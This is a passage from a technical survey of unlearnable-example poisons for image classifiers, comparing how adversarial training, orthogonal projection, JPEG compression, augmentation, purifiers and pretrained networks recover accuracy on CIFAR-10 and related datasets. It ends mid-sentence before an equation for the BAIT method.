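The coloured quadrants have the lowest peak of all 25 poisons, so learning speed alone would predict some of the worst features. But a new head gains 12 points over the random-feature baseline, more than with either form of error-minimising noise. Perhaps a network that learns to detect the colour of a quarter of the picture can use the same detector for sky and sea. The gain may be fragile, because an appendix to the 2023 paper describes the features from class-wise poisons other than random noise as no better than random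 features.

The error-maximising row shows why we cannot tell from a collapse in the original head's accuracy whether the features are improving or getting worse. The accuracy rises and then collapses much as it does with random noise, but the features keep improving with error-maximising noise and get worse with random noise.

### Whether the noise overwrites anything

By the end of training, autoregressive noise completely controls the network's answers. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura added the noise to clean test pictures, accuracy was 100% with noise from the picture's own class and 0% with noise from the next class. But testing the network's answers cannot show whether the noise has overwritten other features.

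The evidence for overwriting is therefore the decline in new-head accuracy that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observed for autoregressive and random noise. The decline is well documented on ResNet-18 and coincides with the network's growing reliance on the noise. But no experiment has varied one while holding the other fixed, so overwriting is only a plausible explanation. Some of the information may also have survived in earlier layers, which a new head can't access.

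### Weights that barely move

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training, while class-wise random noise did not. The peaks of about 33% in the table also suggest that there is no good early stage to return to. In their work on pretrained networks, Li and colleagues also report that effective poisons cause only small parameter changes in a network trained from scratch.

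If the weights stayed where they were, a new head should do about as well as it does on an untrained network. This is roughly true for ResNet-18. On GoogLeNet, for both forms of the noise, even the best saved copy does worse than an untrained network. GoogLeNet's weights must therefore have moved far enough to do damage within the first epoch, which is 391 training steps at a batch size of 128.

Features can be good even when the parameters move very little. Wu and colleagues found that the one-pixel shortcut also kept the parameters close to their starting values, and its features scored nearly 12 points above the baseline, although that gain is uncertain. The direction of the change must matter as well as its size. A better description of error-minimising noise is that the network moves a short distance to a solution that responds to the noise, and further training does little to move it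 away. This would explain the poor features, but it remains a conjecture until somebody measures which features change in those first few hundred steps.

### The same poison in different networks

These explanations do not account for differences between networks. Those differences matter little for error-maximising noise, where a new head gains between 24 and 34 points on all four types of network. We would expect this if different networks use similar features. Ilyas and colleagues found direct evidence that they do by training five types of network on their fixed-rule dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The better a type of network learned from that dataset, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of the same type.

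With autoregressive noise, recovery depends on the network. It is possible from ResNet-18 and apparently from the vision transformer, but hardly from VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The poisoned pictures, and so the information in them, are the same for every network, but the networks differ in how much of it they extract and keep. VGG-16 is not a poor learner in general, since with class-wise random noise it reaches 72.08%, the best result of any network on any of the poisons.

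The vision transformer is also about as vulnerable to these poisons as ResNet-18. With its original head, it scores 17.13% after training on autoregressive noise and 12.19% after training on class-wise error-minimising noise, compared with 13.77% and 14.49% for ResNet-18. The features it learns from both poisons still beat its own baseline.

Recovery therefore depends on both the poison and the learner. It also depends on the images, since class-wise random noise leaves good features on CIFAR-10 but worse than random ones on SVHN. Learning speed could explain all of this if VGG-16 and GoogLeNet learn autoregressive noise sooner than ResNet-18. This would be easy to check with training curves for all three networks, but the published curves for this noise are for ResNet-18, and the results for the other networks give only the best epoch. Each result also seems to come from a single training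 run, so differences of a few points between networks mean little, though the 20-point differences for autoregressive noise are harder to dismiss.

### Never learned, or learned and overwritten?

VGG-16 may never have learned useful features from the autoregressive data, or it may have learned them and then lost them. A first step would be to save copies of the network every few dozen steps during the first epoch and fit a new head to each. If the heads' accuracy rose and then fell, the network must have learned something. Flat accuracy would be less conclusive, because the features might exist in a form that a linear head on the last layer can't use.

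An intervention would be more decisive. It would start with a network that has already learned good features from clean pictures, continue its training on the poisoned set, and fit new heads along the way. A second copy would continue training on clean pictures for the same number of steps, to control for ordinary drift. If the features survive the poisoned training, the poison does not overwrite them, and a network that lacks them after training from scratch on the poisoned set probably never learned them. If they disappear, the poison may be able to overwrite them, but that may not be what happened in the original run.

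Delaying the shortcut would test the original run more directly. The researcher would first shuffle the perturbations among the pictures, so that the noise is present but predicts nothing, and train for a few epochs. They would then return each perturbation to its own picture and continue training. If useful features form during the delay and later vanish, the noise overwrites them. If they form and stay, the network failed to learn them in the original run only because the noise was easier to learn. Repeating this with different delays would show how long the network must train without the shortcut for the features to last.

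When a network learns useful features and then loses them, the trainer only needs to save an early copy. But if it never learns them, no saved copy will help, and the trainer has to change how the network learns from the poisoned pictures.

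## Can a good classifier be trained from the poisoned data alone?

Retraining the last layer requires clean pictures, and some of the resulting accuracy always comes from them. Training on the poisoned set alone avoids this problem, because any accuracy on clean test pictures must then come from the poisoned pictures, their labels and the assumptions built into the learning method, such as the assumption that a faint change should not alter a picture's class. High accuracy is therefore direct evidence that the poison left learnable information in the data, but one method's low accuracy does not show that no such information remains.

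Most of these methods also lower accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training, for example, lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 from about 94% to about 85%. If it reaches 84% on a poisoned set, the poison accounts for one point of the ten-point drop and the method for the rest. Measuring the poison's effect therefore requires comparing each result with the same method's result on clean images.

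### Adversarial training

If $x'_i$ is a poisoned picture and $\rho$ is the budget for the trainer's own loss-raising changes $\eta_i$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f(x'_i+\eta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

Tao and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2021 to expect this to work. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, adversarial training with the owner's budget minimises an upper bound on the loss on clean data. For the training pictures the argument is short. If the owner changed no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, and $\rho\ge\epsilon$, then the clean picture $x_i$ is among the changed versions of $x'_i$ that the trainer's search covers, so

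$$\mathcal{L}(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f(x'_i+\eta;\theta),\,y_i)$$

A network with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned pictures must therefore also fit the clean ones, although it wasn't trained on them. Likewise, if the network classifies 60% of the poisoned pictures correctly under every allowed change, it classifies at least 60% of the clean training pictures correctly. A trainer can estimate that percentage without any clean data, though only roughly, because practical searches don't always find the worst change. The bound does not guarantee that training will lower the adversarial loss, and accuracy on new pictures also depends on how well the network generalises.

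Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 on their eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. On nine of them, ResNet-18 reached an accuracy between 84.09% and 87.07%, compared with 87.16% on clean images. One of the nine used robust error-minimising noise, which its designers built to withstand adversarial training.

The other two poisons both contain the one-pixel shortcut, and on these the network scored only about 12%. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the shortcut's largest change to any pixel value in a typical picture was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a budget of 8/255 allows about 0.03. The clean picture is therefore far outside the range the trainer searches, and the bound does not apply.

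However, exceeding the budget is not enough to defeat adversarial training. Autoregressive noise changes its most altered pixel by 0.09, three times the budget, yet the network still recovered to 84.09% accuracy. This noise has almost the same overall size as the one-pixel shortcut, but it is spread over the whole picture, so many small changes can disrupt the pattern. The one-pixel shortcut is concentrated in one place, which adversarial training can hardly alter. Cai and colleagues also found that adversarial training fails on the one-pixel shortcut, with 11.08% accuracy, but *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.28%, so the training recipe has some influence.

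### How much the trainer's budget matters

Zhu and colleagues repeated adversarial training with four budgets. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training data | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Error-maximising | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
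| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable error-minimising | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| Entangled features | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| Zhu and colleagues' poison | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

With a budget of 8/255, the first five poisons lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points compared with clean data. A network trained only on pictures poisoned with autoregressive noise at 2/255 reached 92.45%, slightly more than the same method achieves on clean pictures and only two points below ordinary training on clean data. This noise therefore removes almost nothing that a network needs to classify CIFAR-10.

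The robust and stable versions of error-minimising noise work when the trainer's budget is at most half the owner's, but fail when it is 6/255. They therefore protect the data only from a trainer who chooses too small a budget. A trainer who does not know which poison is present can use a budget of 8/255, although the method then loses about nine points on clean data.

The entangled-features poison has the opposite weakness. It lowers accuracy by nine points under adversarial training at 8/255 but hardly affects ordinary training, so a trainer who tries both gets nearly 92%.

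Zhu and colleagues designed their own poison to make the features of all pictures in a class as similar as possible, to reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features. It is the only poison in the table that both ruins ordinary training and substantially lowers accuracy at 8/255, to 14.5 points below the clean result. Even so, a network trained only on the poisoned pictures classifies 70.56% of the test set correctly.

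### Projecting the perturbation out

When every picture of a class has the same perturbation, a linear classifier trained on the pixels will largely learn that perturbation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turned this into a way of removing it, called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned pictures for 20 epochs. For CIFAR-10 its weights form a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
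2. Factor the matrix as $W=QR$, where the ten columns of $Q$ have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and span the same directions as the columns of $W$.
3. Replace every picture $x$ with $x-QQ^{\top}x$, which removes the part of the picture that lies along those ten directions.
4. Train an ordinary network on the result.

For example, suppose each picture has three pixels and belongs to one of two classes. The owner adds $(0,3,4)$ to pictures of one class and subtracts it from pictures of the other. A linear classifier for two classes needs only one weight vector. If it learns $(0,3,4)$, the direction to remove is $q=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$.

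In the first class, poisoning changes the clean picture $(5,10,5)$ to $(5,13,9)$, whose component along $q$ is $0.6\times13+0.8\times9=15$. Subtracting $15q=(0,9,12)$ leaves $(5,4,-3)$. In the second class, the same picture would become $(5,7,1)$, with a component of 5, and subtracting $5q=(0,3,4)$ also leaves $(5,4,-3)$. The subtraction removes the perturbation in both cases, but it also removes the clean picture's own component along $q$. A perturbation perpendicular to $q$, such as $(4,0,0)$, would be left unchanged.

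The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy in the experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Linearly separable patches | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One-pixel, class-wise | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
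| Coloured quadrants, class-wise | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| One-pixel plus error-minimising | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

For the four class-wise poisons, projection gives 86.87% to 90.37% accuracy, within about three points of its result on clean data. One of these poisons is class-wise error-minimising noise. Ordinary training on those images produced nothing useful, and the resulting features were worse than random ones in the last-layer test. With ten of the images' 3,072 dimensions removed, a network trained on them reaches 89.98%, so the images evidently still contained useful information that ordinary training failed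 to learn.

Subtracting the average picture of each class does not work, though it seems simpler. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got about 13% accuracy with it on both the patches and the one-pixel shortcut. The average contains real features of the class as well as the perturbation, and the trainer can't subtract it from a test picture, whose class is unknown.

Projection fails on error-maximising, autoregressive and robust error-minimising noise. On these poisons, the linear classifier learns weights that resemble those it learns from clean pictures, so projection removes some of the content and leaves the noise. Projection also succeeds on the neural tangent poison, which is harder to explain because a linear classifier fits those pictures worse than any others.

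On CIFAR-100, the method has to remove 100 directions, and accuracy on clean data falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. Accuracy is higher, at 51.23%, on images with class-wise random noise. A strong perturbation makes the linear classifier rely less on the real features of the classes, so the projection removes fewer of them. The method's accuracy on clean data is therefore not always an upper limit on its accuracy on poisoned data.

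### Conflicting results for autoregressive noise

Zhu and colleagues report 84.69% for projection on autoregressive noise, compared with 13.03% in the 2023 paper. Wang and colleagues found 29.45% with ResNet-18 and 15.73% with VGG-19. Cai and colleagues also list 13.03%, but all their projection figures for older poisons and clean data match the 2023 figures to the second decimal, so they probably copied these figures rather than independently confirming them.

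The papers agree much better on other poisons. For robust error-minimising noise, the three sets of experiments gave 25.83%, 29.61% and 30.18%. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the autoregressive data or how the network trained on them, not from the projection.

The low figures are consistent with how the method works. A linear classifier fits autoregressively poisoned images no better than clean ones, so the ten directions it finds should contain little of the noise. Zhu and colleagues may have used a different version of the poison. They describe limiting their perturbations to 8/255 per pixel, whereas the original noise is limited in overall size and exceeds 8/255 in some pixels. They also trained their networks for 200 epochs, while the 2023 experiments used 60. Running both procedures on the same files would settle the matter.

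The conflict affects what projection can do, but it doesn't change the answer for autoregressive noise, since adversarial training recovers the information anyway.

### Compression and filtering

A trainer can also process the pictures before training on them. The table below, again from Zhu and colleagues, compares JPEG compression with methods that the next two parts of this section describe.

| Training data | JPEG | Loss-raising augmentation | Autoencoder (D-VAE) | Diffusion (AVA) | Diffusion (LE) |
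|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.71% | 93.28% | 93.29% | 89.15% | 92.32% |
| Error-minimising | 82.78% | 91.41% | 91.42% | 86.62% | 90.93% |
| Neural tangent | 80.84% | 93.39% | 89.21% | 85.13% | 87.31% |
| Autoregressive | 82.79% | 93.32% | 91.11% | 88.38% | 89.75% |
| Robust error-minimising | 82.59% | 69.63% | 86.38% | 86.28% | 90.14% |
| Stable error-minimising | 81.86% | 70.53% | 88.55% | 87.30% | 88.25% |
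| Game-theoretic | 83.10% | 85.39% | 90.58% | 86.63% | 84.83% |
| Zhu and colleagues' poison | 81.35% | 67.14% | 84.86% | 86.18% | 84.30% |

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards much of the fine detail in each. Strong compression lowers accuracy by nearly 12 points even with clean pictures, but poisoning the pictures then lowers it almost no further. Zhu and colleagues tested nine poisons this way, and accuracy was between 80.84% and 83.10% for all of them, including their own, which had held adversarial training to 70.56%. JPEG has no information about what animals or vehicles look like, so the classifier must have learned this from the poisoned pictures.

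The same setting works on all nine poisons, so the trainer does not have to identify the poison first. Lighter compression gives higher accuracy, but the results are less consistent across poisons. At JPEG quality 30, a network reached 88.17% accuracy when trained on clean pictures, 88.41% when trained on pictures with autoregressive noise, and 81.50% when trained on pictures with the neural tangent poison.

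Removing fine detail with a low-pass filter is less effective than JPEG compression. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a filter that left clean accuracy at 90.41% raised accuracy to only 54.16% on the separable patches and 23.56% on error-minimising noise. JPEG may work better because it also rounds off some of the coarser detail. Kim and Sandoval-Segura point out that JPEG has several steps, which makes it difficult to tell which one destroys a perturbation.

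CUDA is a poison that works by blurring. The owner draws one random blur filter for each class and applies it to every picture of that class. This changes the pictures far more than the other poisons do. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures reached 23.25% accuracy with ordinary training and 44.40% with adversarial training. Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened each picture with a random filter, so that pictures of one class no longer shared the same blur, and then kept only the lowest 30% of spatial frequencies. Random sharpening alone gave 29.01% accuracy and frequency filtering alone gave at most 37.48%, but the two together gave 78.53%.

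That is almost 16 points below the 94.34% reached by ordinary training on clean data, and there is no result for the same treatment on clean pictures. The filtering probably causes part of the gap. But blurring, unlike added noise, can destroy fine detail directly, so CUDA may remove some information that no training method could recover.

### Augmentation that raises the loss

Common forms of augmentation don't help against most poisons. Cutout blanks out a random square, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and Mixup blends two pictures. Zhu and colleagues tried all three on eight poisons, and accuracy never exceeded 28%. The one-pixel shortcut, the poison that best defeats adversarial training, is an exception. Cai and colleagues raised accuracy on it from 15.56% to 76.40% with CutMix and to 61.68% with Cutout, presumably because both sometimes remove the altered pixel.

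UEraser, the method in the "loss-raising augmentation" column, makes several randomly altered copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. A network that relies on the shortcut has a low loss while the shortcut is intact, so a high loss suggests that the alteration has damaged it. The changes can be much larger than 8/255 because they include shuffled colour channels and strong distortions. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) used this selection for the first 50 of 200 epochs, then a single random alteration per picture. The network's accuracy was 83.88% to 90.21% across six poisons, compared with 91.93% on clean data.

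Reported results for UEraser vary a lot. On autoregressive noise, its accuracy was 93.32% in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, 89.36% in that by Dang and colleagues and 45.83% in that by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 epochs and the other two groups for 200. This may explain much of the difference, since the network has to see many versions of each picture.

Dang and colleagues tried to improve on random choice by learning which alterations to use. They first train a network $f_w$ on the poisoned data until it relies on the shortcut, and then keep it fixed. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a transformation $T_\theta$, which combines up to 18 standard operations such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, to minimise

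$$-\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards changes that raise the fixed network's loss. The other two keep the changed image close to the original in features $\phi$ and in pixel values.

A transformation learned on error-minimising noise gave 80.0% accuracy on that poison but only 22.10% on autoregressive noise. It gave 54.95% on the neural tangent poison, and Dang and colleagues raised this to 85.88% by learning a new transformation on that poison. The learned transformation evidently fits one shortcut and does not work well on others. UEraser's fixed set of operations did better on all six poisons.

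This method uses some outside information, because the features $\phi$ come from a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network probably contributes little knowledge about the classes, though, since it only limits how far an alteration may go, and the final classifier trains on poisoned pictures alone.

### Purification and imported information

Purifiers try to reconstruct the clean picture from the poisoned one. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. An autoencoder compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The autoencoder D-VAE limits how much information the code can hold, so some information is lost.

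With each of the three purifiers in the table, accuracy reaches at least 84% on every poison, usually within five points of what the same purifier gives on clean data, so the poisons fail as protection against them. Whether this shows that the poisoned data contain enough information to train a good classifier depends on how the purifier was trained. A diffusion model learns from its own training set what natural pictures look like. If that set contains clean pictures of animals and vehicles, the model can add details that the poisoned pictures lack, and the classifier then learns partly from those details. The result would be evidence that the poisoned data are sufficient only if the purifier had also been trained on them alone.

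An autoencoder can learn from the poisoned pictures alone, since it needs no labels or clean originals. Diffusion models can in principle learn from them too, but they may then learn to reproduce the perturbation. To measure how much information a purifier adds from clean training data, a researcher could train one copy of it on clean pictures and another on the poisoned set, then compare classifiers trained on the two purified sets.

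This uncertainty matters little for most of the poisons in the table, because JPEG compression uses no outside data and already brings accuracy to within two points of what it achieves on clean data. It matters more for the last few points of accuracy. D-VAE reaches 91.42% on error-minimising noise, compared with 82.78% for JPEG, and part of that gain could come from clean data if the purifier was trained on any.

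### Networks that miss the shortcut

Some networks recover the information through ordinary training because they can't detect the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues trained several small networks this way. Those with two and three layers are fully connected, meaning each unit has a separate weight for every pixel instead of a filter that slides across the picture. Another, LeNet-5, is a small convolutional network from 1998.

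| Training data | Two layers | Three layers | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.15% | 62.12% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Autoregressive | 56.75% | 62.02% | 73.33% | 17.41% |
| Error-maximising | 55.78% | 61.03% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
| Stable error-minimising | 50.79% | 54.44% | 22.94% | 14.78% |
| Robust error-minimising | 47.37% | 48.61% | 29.97% | 22.94% |
| Neural tangent | 39.34% | 44.81% | 44.06% | 23.11% |
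| Error-minimising | 32.50% | 28.54% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| Game-theoretic | 22.08% | 16.97% | 13.30% | 12.04% |
| Zhu and colleagues' poison | 17.82% | 14.16% | 10.80% | 9.95% |

The two-layer network reaches 56.75% accuracy when trained on data with autoregressive noise and 56.15% when trained on clean data, so the poison does not reduce its accuracy. The three-layer network beats ResNet-18 by almost 45 points on the same poisoned images, although it is a far worse classifier when both are trained on clean data. Sliding filters detect this noise more easily than fully connected networks do. Error-maximising noise, which is made using a convolutional network, also has almost no effect on the two fully connected networks, probably because it exploits features that only convolutional networks respond to.

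None of these networks is a good classifier, so they don't show whether one can be trained from the poisoned data alone. They do show that the pictures still contain the class information a simple network can use. Since the networks in each row were trained on identical data, they also show how much the result depends on a network's built-in assumptions.

The newest poison in the table also reduces the two-layer network's accuracy to 17.82%. A linear classifier still reaches 36.60% on it, compared with 39.13% on clean pictures. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the linear classifier's lack of a feature extractor. It works directly on the pixels, which the owner can change only slightly, while deeper networks can amplify a small change as it passes through the layers.

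### New poisons that resist these methods

Two poisons from 2026 withstand most of the methods above. Cai and colleagues produced one of them, FUSE, with a generator network. They randomly deleted a band of spatial frequencies at each training step, so the remaining frequencies had to work as a shortcut on their own. FUSE stays within the 8/255 budget.

On data poisoned with FUSE, adversarial training gave 10.80% accuracy (84.99% on clean data), D-VAE 12.23% (93.29%) and projection 10.50% (90.16%). Heavy compression did better, with JPEG at quality 10 and a low-pass filter giving 54.56%, against 82.24% for the same treatment on clean pictures. Cai and colleagues describe the accuracy under compression as close to random guessing, which is true at high JPEG quality but not for this result. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, the same JPEG quality gave only 5.70%, against 54.60% on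 clean pictures.

The result for adversarial training seems to conflict with the bound, because FUSE stays within the usual budget, but there are two possible explanations. If the trainer's budget was below 8/255, the bound does not apply. If it was 8/255 or more, a network that classifies only about 11% of clean pictures correctly can't have done much better on the poisoned training pictures under the worst allowed changes. Its training would have failed outright instead of learning a shortcut, and the trainer could see that without clean data. Testing a series of budgets, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

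Wang and colleagues change each picture in two ways. They add a sample-wise perturbation within 8/255 that pushes the picture towards a wrong class, much as error-maximising noise does. They also shift the red, green and blue brightness of the whole picture by amounts that depend on its class. The colour shift has to meet a limit on visual similarity rather than the 8/255 limit, so the owner can change the pictures more than with most earlier poisons, and adversarial training at 8/255 no longer comes with a guarantee.

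On this poison, ResNet-18 reached 13.26% accuracy with ordinary training, 19.55% with loss-raising augmentation, 24.96% with adversarial training and 28.88% with JPEG compression. A diffusion purifier called ECLIPSE reached 57.49%, though the same doubt about imported information applies. The colour shift accounts for most of the resistance to JPEG. JPEG brought accuracy to 80.66% when Wang and colleagues applied only the pixel perturbation, but to 47.25% when they applied only the colour shift.

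They also tried to address this weakness by normalising the brightness of each colour channel in every picture before compressing it. This raised accuracy from 28.88% with JPEG alone to 67.97%. Under the same treatment, six older poisons gave between 79.22% and 81.89%, which is 11 to 14 points higher. Part of the colour signal may survive normalisation, for instance where the shift pushed pixels to the end of the brightness range. But the extra step, which uses no clean pictures, recovered more than half of the accuracy that this poison had appeared to remove.

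## Does the poison work when features are learned before or without its labels?

A shortcut is useful to a network only because it predicts the labels. Most of the methods in the previous section try to weaken the shortcut while learning features from the poisoned pictures and their labels together. A trainer can instead start from a network that learned its features from other pictures, or learn features from the poisoned pictures without their labels. Both approaches recover a lot of accuracy, but the first uses information from outside the poisoned set, which makes its results harder to interpret.

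### Starting from a pretrained network

Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet, gave it a ten-class head and trained all its layers on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. They repeated this with networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison | Random start | Pretrained on SVHN | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
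|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 28.33% | 48.58% | 61.82% |
| Transferable | 10.67% | 49.00% | 82.26% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 37.91% | 60.88% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable patches | 13.54% | 38.53% | 60.64% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25% | 15.55% | 27.05% | 23.17% |
| None (clean data) | – | – | – | 84.10% |

The transferable poison lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy by only 1.4 points, although Ren, Xu and colleagues designed it to keep working when the training method changes (*Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, 2022). On CIFAR-100, four of these five poisons left the ImageNet network within two points of its clean accuracy of 55.73%. The game-theoretic poison holds up best on CIFAR-10, but not on every network. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on it.

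To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced the weights in the network's four groups of layers with random ones, one group at a time. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more groups, until the whole network was being trained from scratch.

They also measured how far the weights moved. If $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the weights during epoch $i$, the total movement after $t$ epochs is

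$$v_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2$$

Ye and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained from scratch update their weights more slowly and by smaller amounts on poisoned data. Li and colleagues found the same for error-minimising noise. But the pretrained network's weights moved about as far on the poisoned data as on clean data. They take this as a sign that the network had gone back to learning real content.

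That is weak evidence by itself. The sum counts every step, so a network that drifts back and forth can get the same total as one that travels a long way, and the total doesn't show what either network learned. The learning curves are more convincing because the pretrained network's training and test accuracy rose together on error-minimising noise. A network that had learned only the noise would have improved only on the training set.

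### How much of this comes from ImageNet?

ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so features learned from it already separate most of the CIFAR-10 classes. The poisoned set has to do little more than link those features to the ten labels, and a modest number of pictures can be enough for that. In the mixing experiments, the same pretrained network reached 67.57% accuracy with only 5,000 clean pictures and 61.82% with all 50,000 pictures carrying error-minimising noise. The poisoned set could therefore have contributed very little to the 61.82%.

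The same explanation does not work for the transferable poison, because the network needed about 40,000 clean pictures to match its 82.72%.

Pretraining on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is a better test because it contains no animals or vehicles. The pretrained network has general-purpose filters for edges and colours, but it has to learn from the poisoned pictures how to tell a frog from a truck. With the transferable poison, it reached 49.00% accuracy, compared with 10.67% from a random start, so those pictures evidently contain usable class information. With error-minimising noise, the gain was only 12 points. Both results would be easier to judge alongside a network that started from the same SVHN weights and trained on a few hundred clean pictures.

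Li and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on poisoned pictures of 100 other classes it had never seen. It reached between 51.98% and 59.44% accuracy on four of the five poisons in the table and 37.72% on the game-theoretic one. However, the perturbations were made for CIFAR-10 and may have been weak on larger pictures. Li and colleagues also give no result for a network without pretraining for comparison.

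### Freezing the early layers

In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze some pretrained layers and trained the rest on the poisoned data. A ResNet-18 has four residual blocks (groups of layers), and the results depended heavily on which ones they froze.

| Training data | First two blocks frozen | First block frozen | Last two blocks frozen | Nothing frozen |
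|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.54% | 95.21% | 93.42% | 93.40% |
| Autoregressive | 79.27% | 33.61% | 12.41% | 13.91% |
| Neural tangent | 67.12% | 29.34% | 14.57% | 11.83% |
| Error-minimising | 64.93% | 55.48% | 43.15% | 18.47% |
| Robust error-minimising | 45.76% | 29.38% | 24.83% | 17.25% |

The 18.47% in the last column, for error-minimising noise with no layers frozen, comes from training from scratch. Wang and colleagues discuss it that way, and the same five poisoned-data figures appear again in a later table under a heading that they define as training from random weights. The 18.47% is therefore comparable to the 16.42% that Li and colleagues got from a random start, and it does not contradict the 61.82% they got by training all the layers of a pretrained network. Wang and colleagues do not report what a pretrained network reaches when all its layers can change.

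Results for robust error-minimising noise differ. Li and colleagues' network reached 74.46% accuracy with nothing frozen, whereas Wang and colleagues' reached only 45.76% with the first two blocks protected. Li and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001 may explain the difference. Their network reached just 84.10% on clean data, which suggests that it stayed close to its pretrained weights and had less opportunity to learn the noise. Wang and colleagues' result for autoregressive noise also varied between experiments. It was 79.27% at first but 64.05% in later experiments, which they describe as freezing the first convolution and the first block.

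Such differences are too small to explain the contrast between early and late layers. Li and colleagues also found that freezing either of the first two groups of layers raised accuracy for several poisons, and freezing either of the last two lowered it.

### Do early layers filter out the noise?

Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by what the early layers let through. They compared the features $\Phi$ of a clean picture with those of its poisoned version, using the ratio

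$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

In a network trained from scratch on the poisoned data, this ratio grew from layer to layer, so the network was amplifying the perturbation. When the first layers were pretrained and frozen, the ratio stayed small throughout the network. If the perturbation never reaches the later layers, they can't learn it as a shortcut and can lower the loss only by learning from the picture.

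They attribute the filtering to spatial frequency. Photographs have most of their energy in broad, smooth variation, and layers trained on photographs respond mainly to that. The perturbations have relatively more energy in medium and fine detail. On this account, a frozen early layer filters the perturbations out of the features in roughly the way JPEG compression filters them out of the picture.

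Wang and colleagues call this semantic filtering, and they tested it by trying to strengthen the filter. During pretraining, they attached small classifiers to the early layers to train those layers' features to predict the class. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on error-minimising noise from 57.71% to 72.04%, and giving the extra classifiers more weight raised it to 80.57%.

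The test doesn't show whether early layers trained this way block more noise or just pass on better features for telling objects apart, which would raise accuracy even if just as much noise got through. Results for the same networks on clean data would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any. Wang and colleagues also didn't include error-maximising noise, which would be a more direct test because it contains real features that a filter blocking only unnatural patterns should let through.

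### Poisons made for pretrained networks

The data owner could respond by making the noise with a pretrained network. Li and colleagues tried this with three older methods. The pretrained network's accuracy fell from 74.46% to 56.08% with robust error-minimising noise, but changed by two percentage points or less with error-minimising noise and the transferable poison.

Wang and colleagues got much stronger results by also freezing early layers while making the noise. Their best version limited accuracy to 10–28%, depending on which layers the trainer froze. But this worked only when the owner and the trainer used the same downloaded weights. With other weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more. An owner can't know which network a trainer will download, so both groups looked for poisons that depend less on particular weights.

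Li and colleagues' answer is BAIT, which ties each perturbation to a label that conflicts with the picture. There is one perturbation $\delta^j$ for each class $j$, and the owner solves

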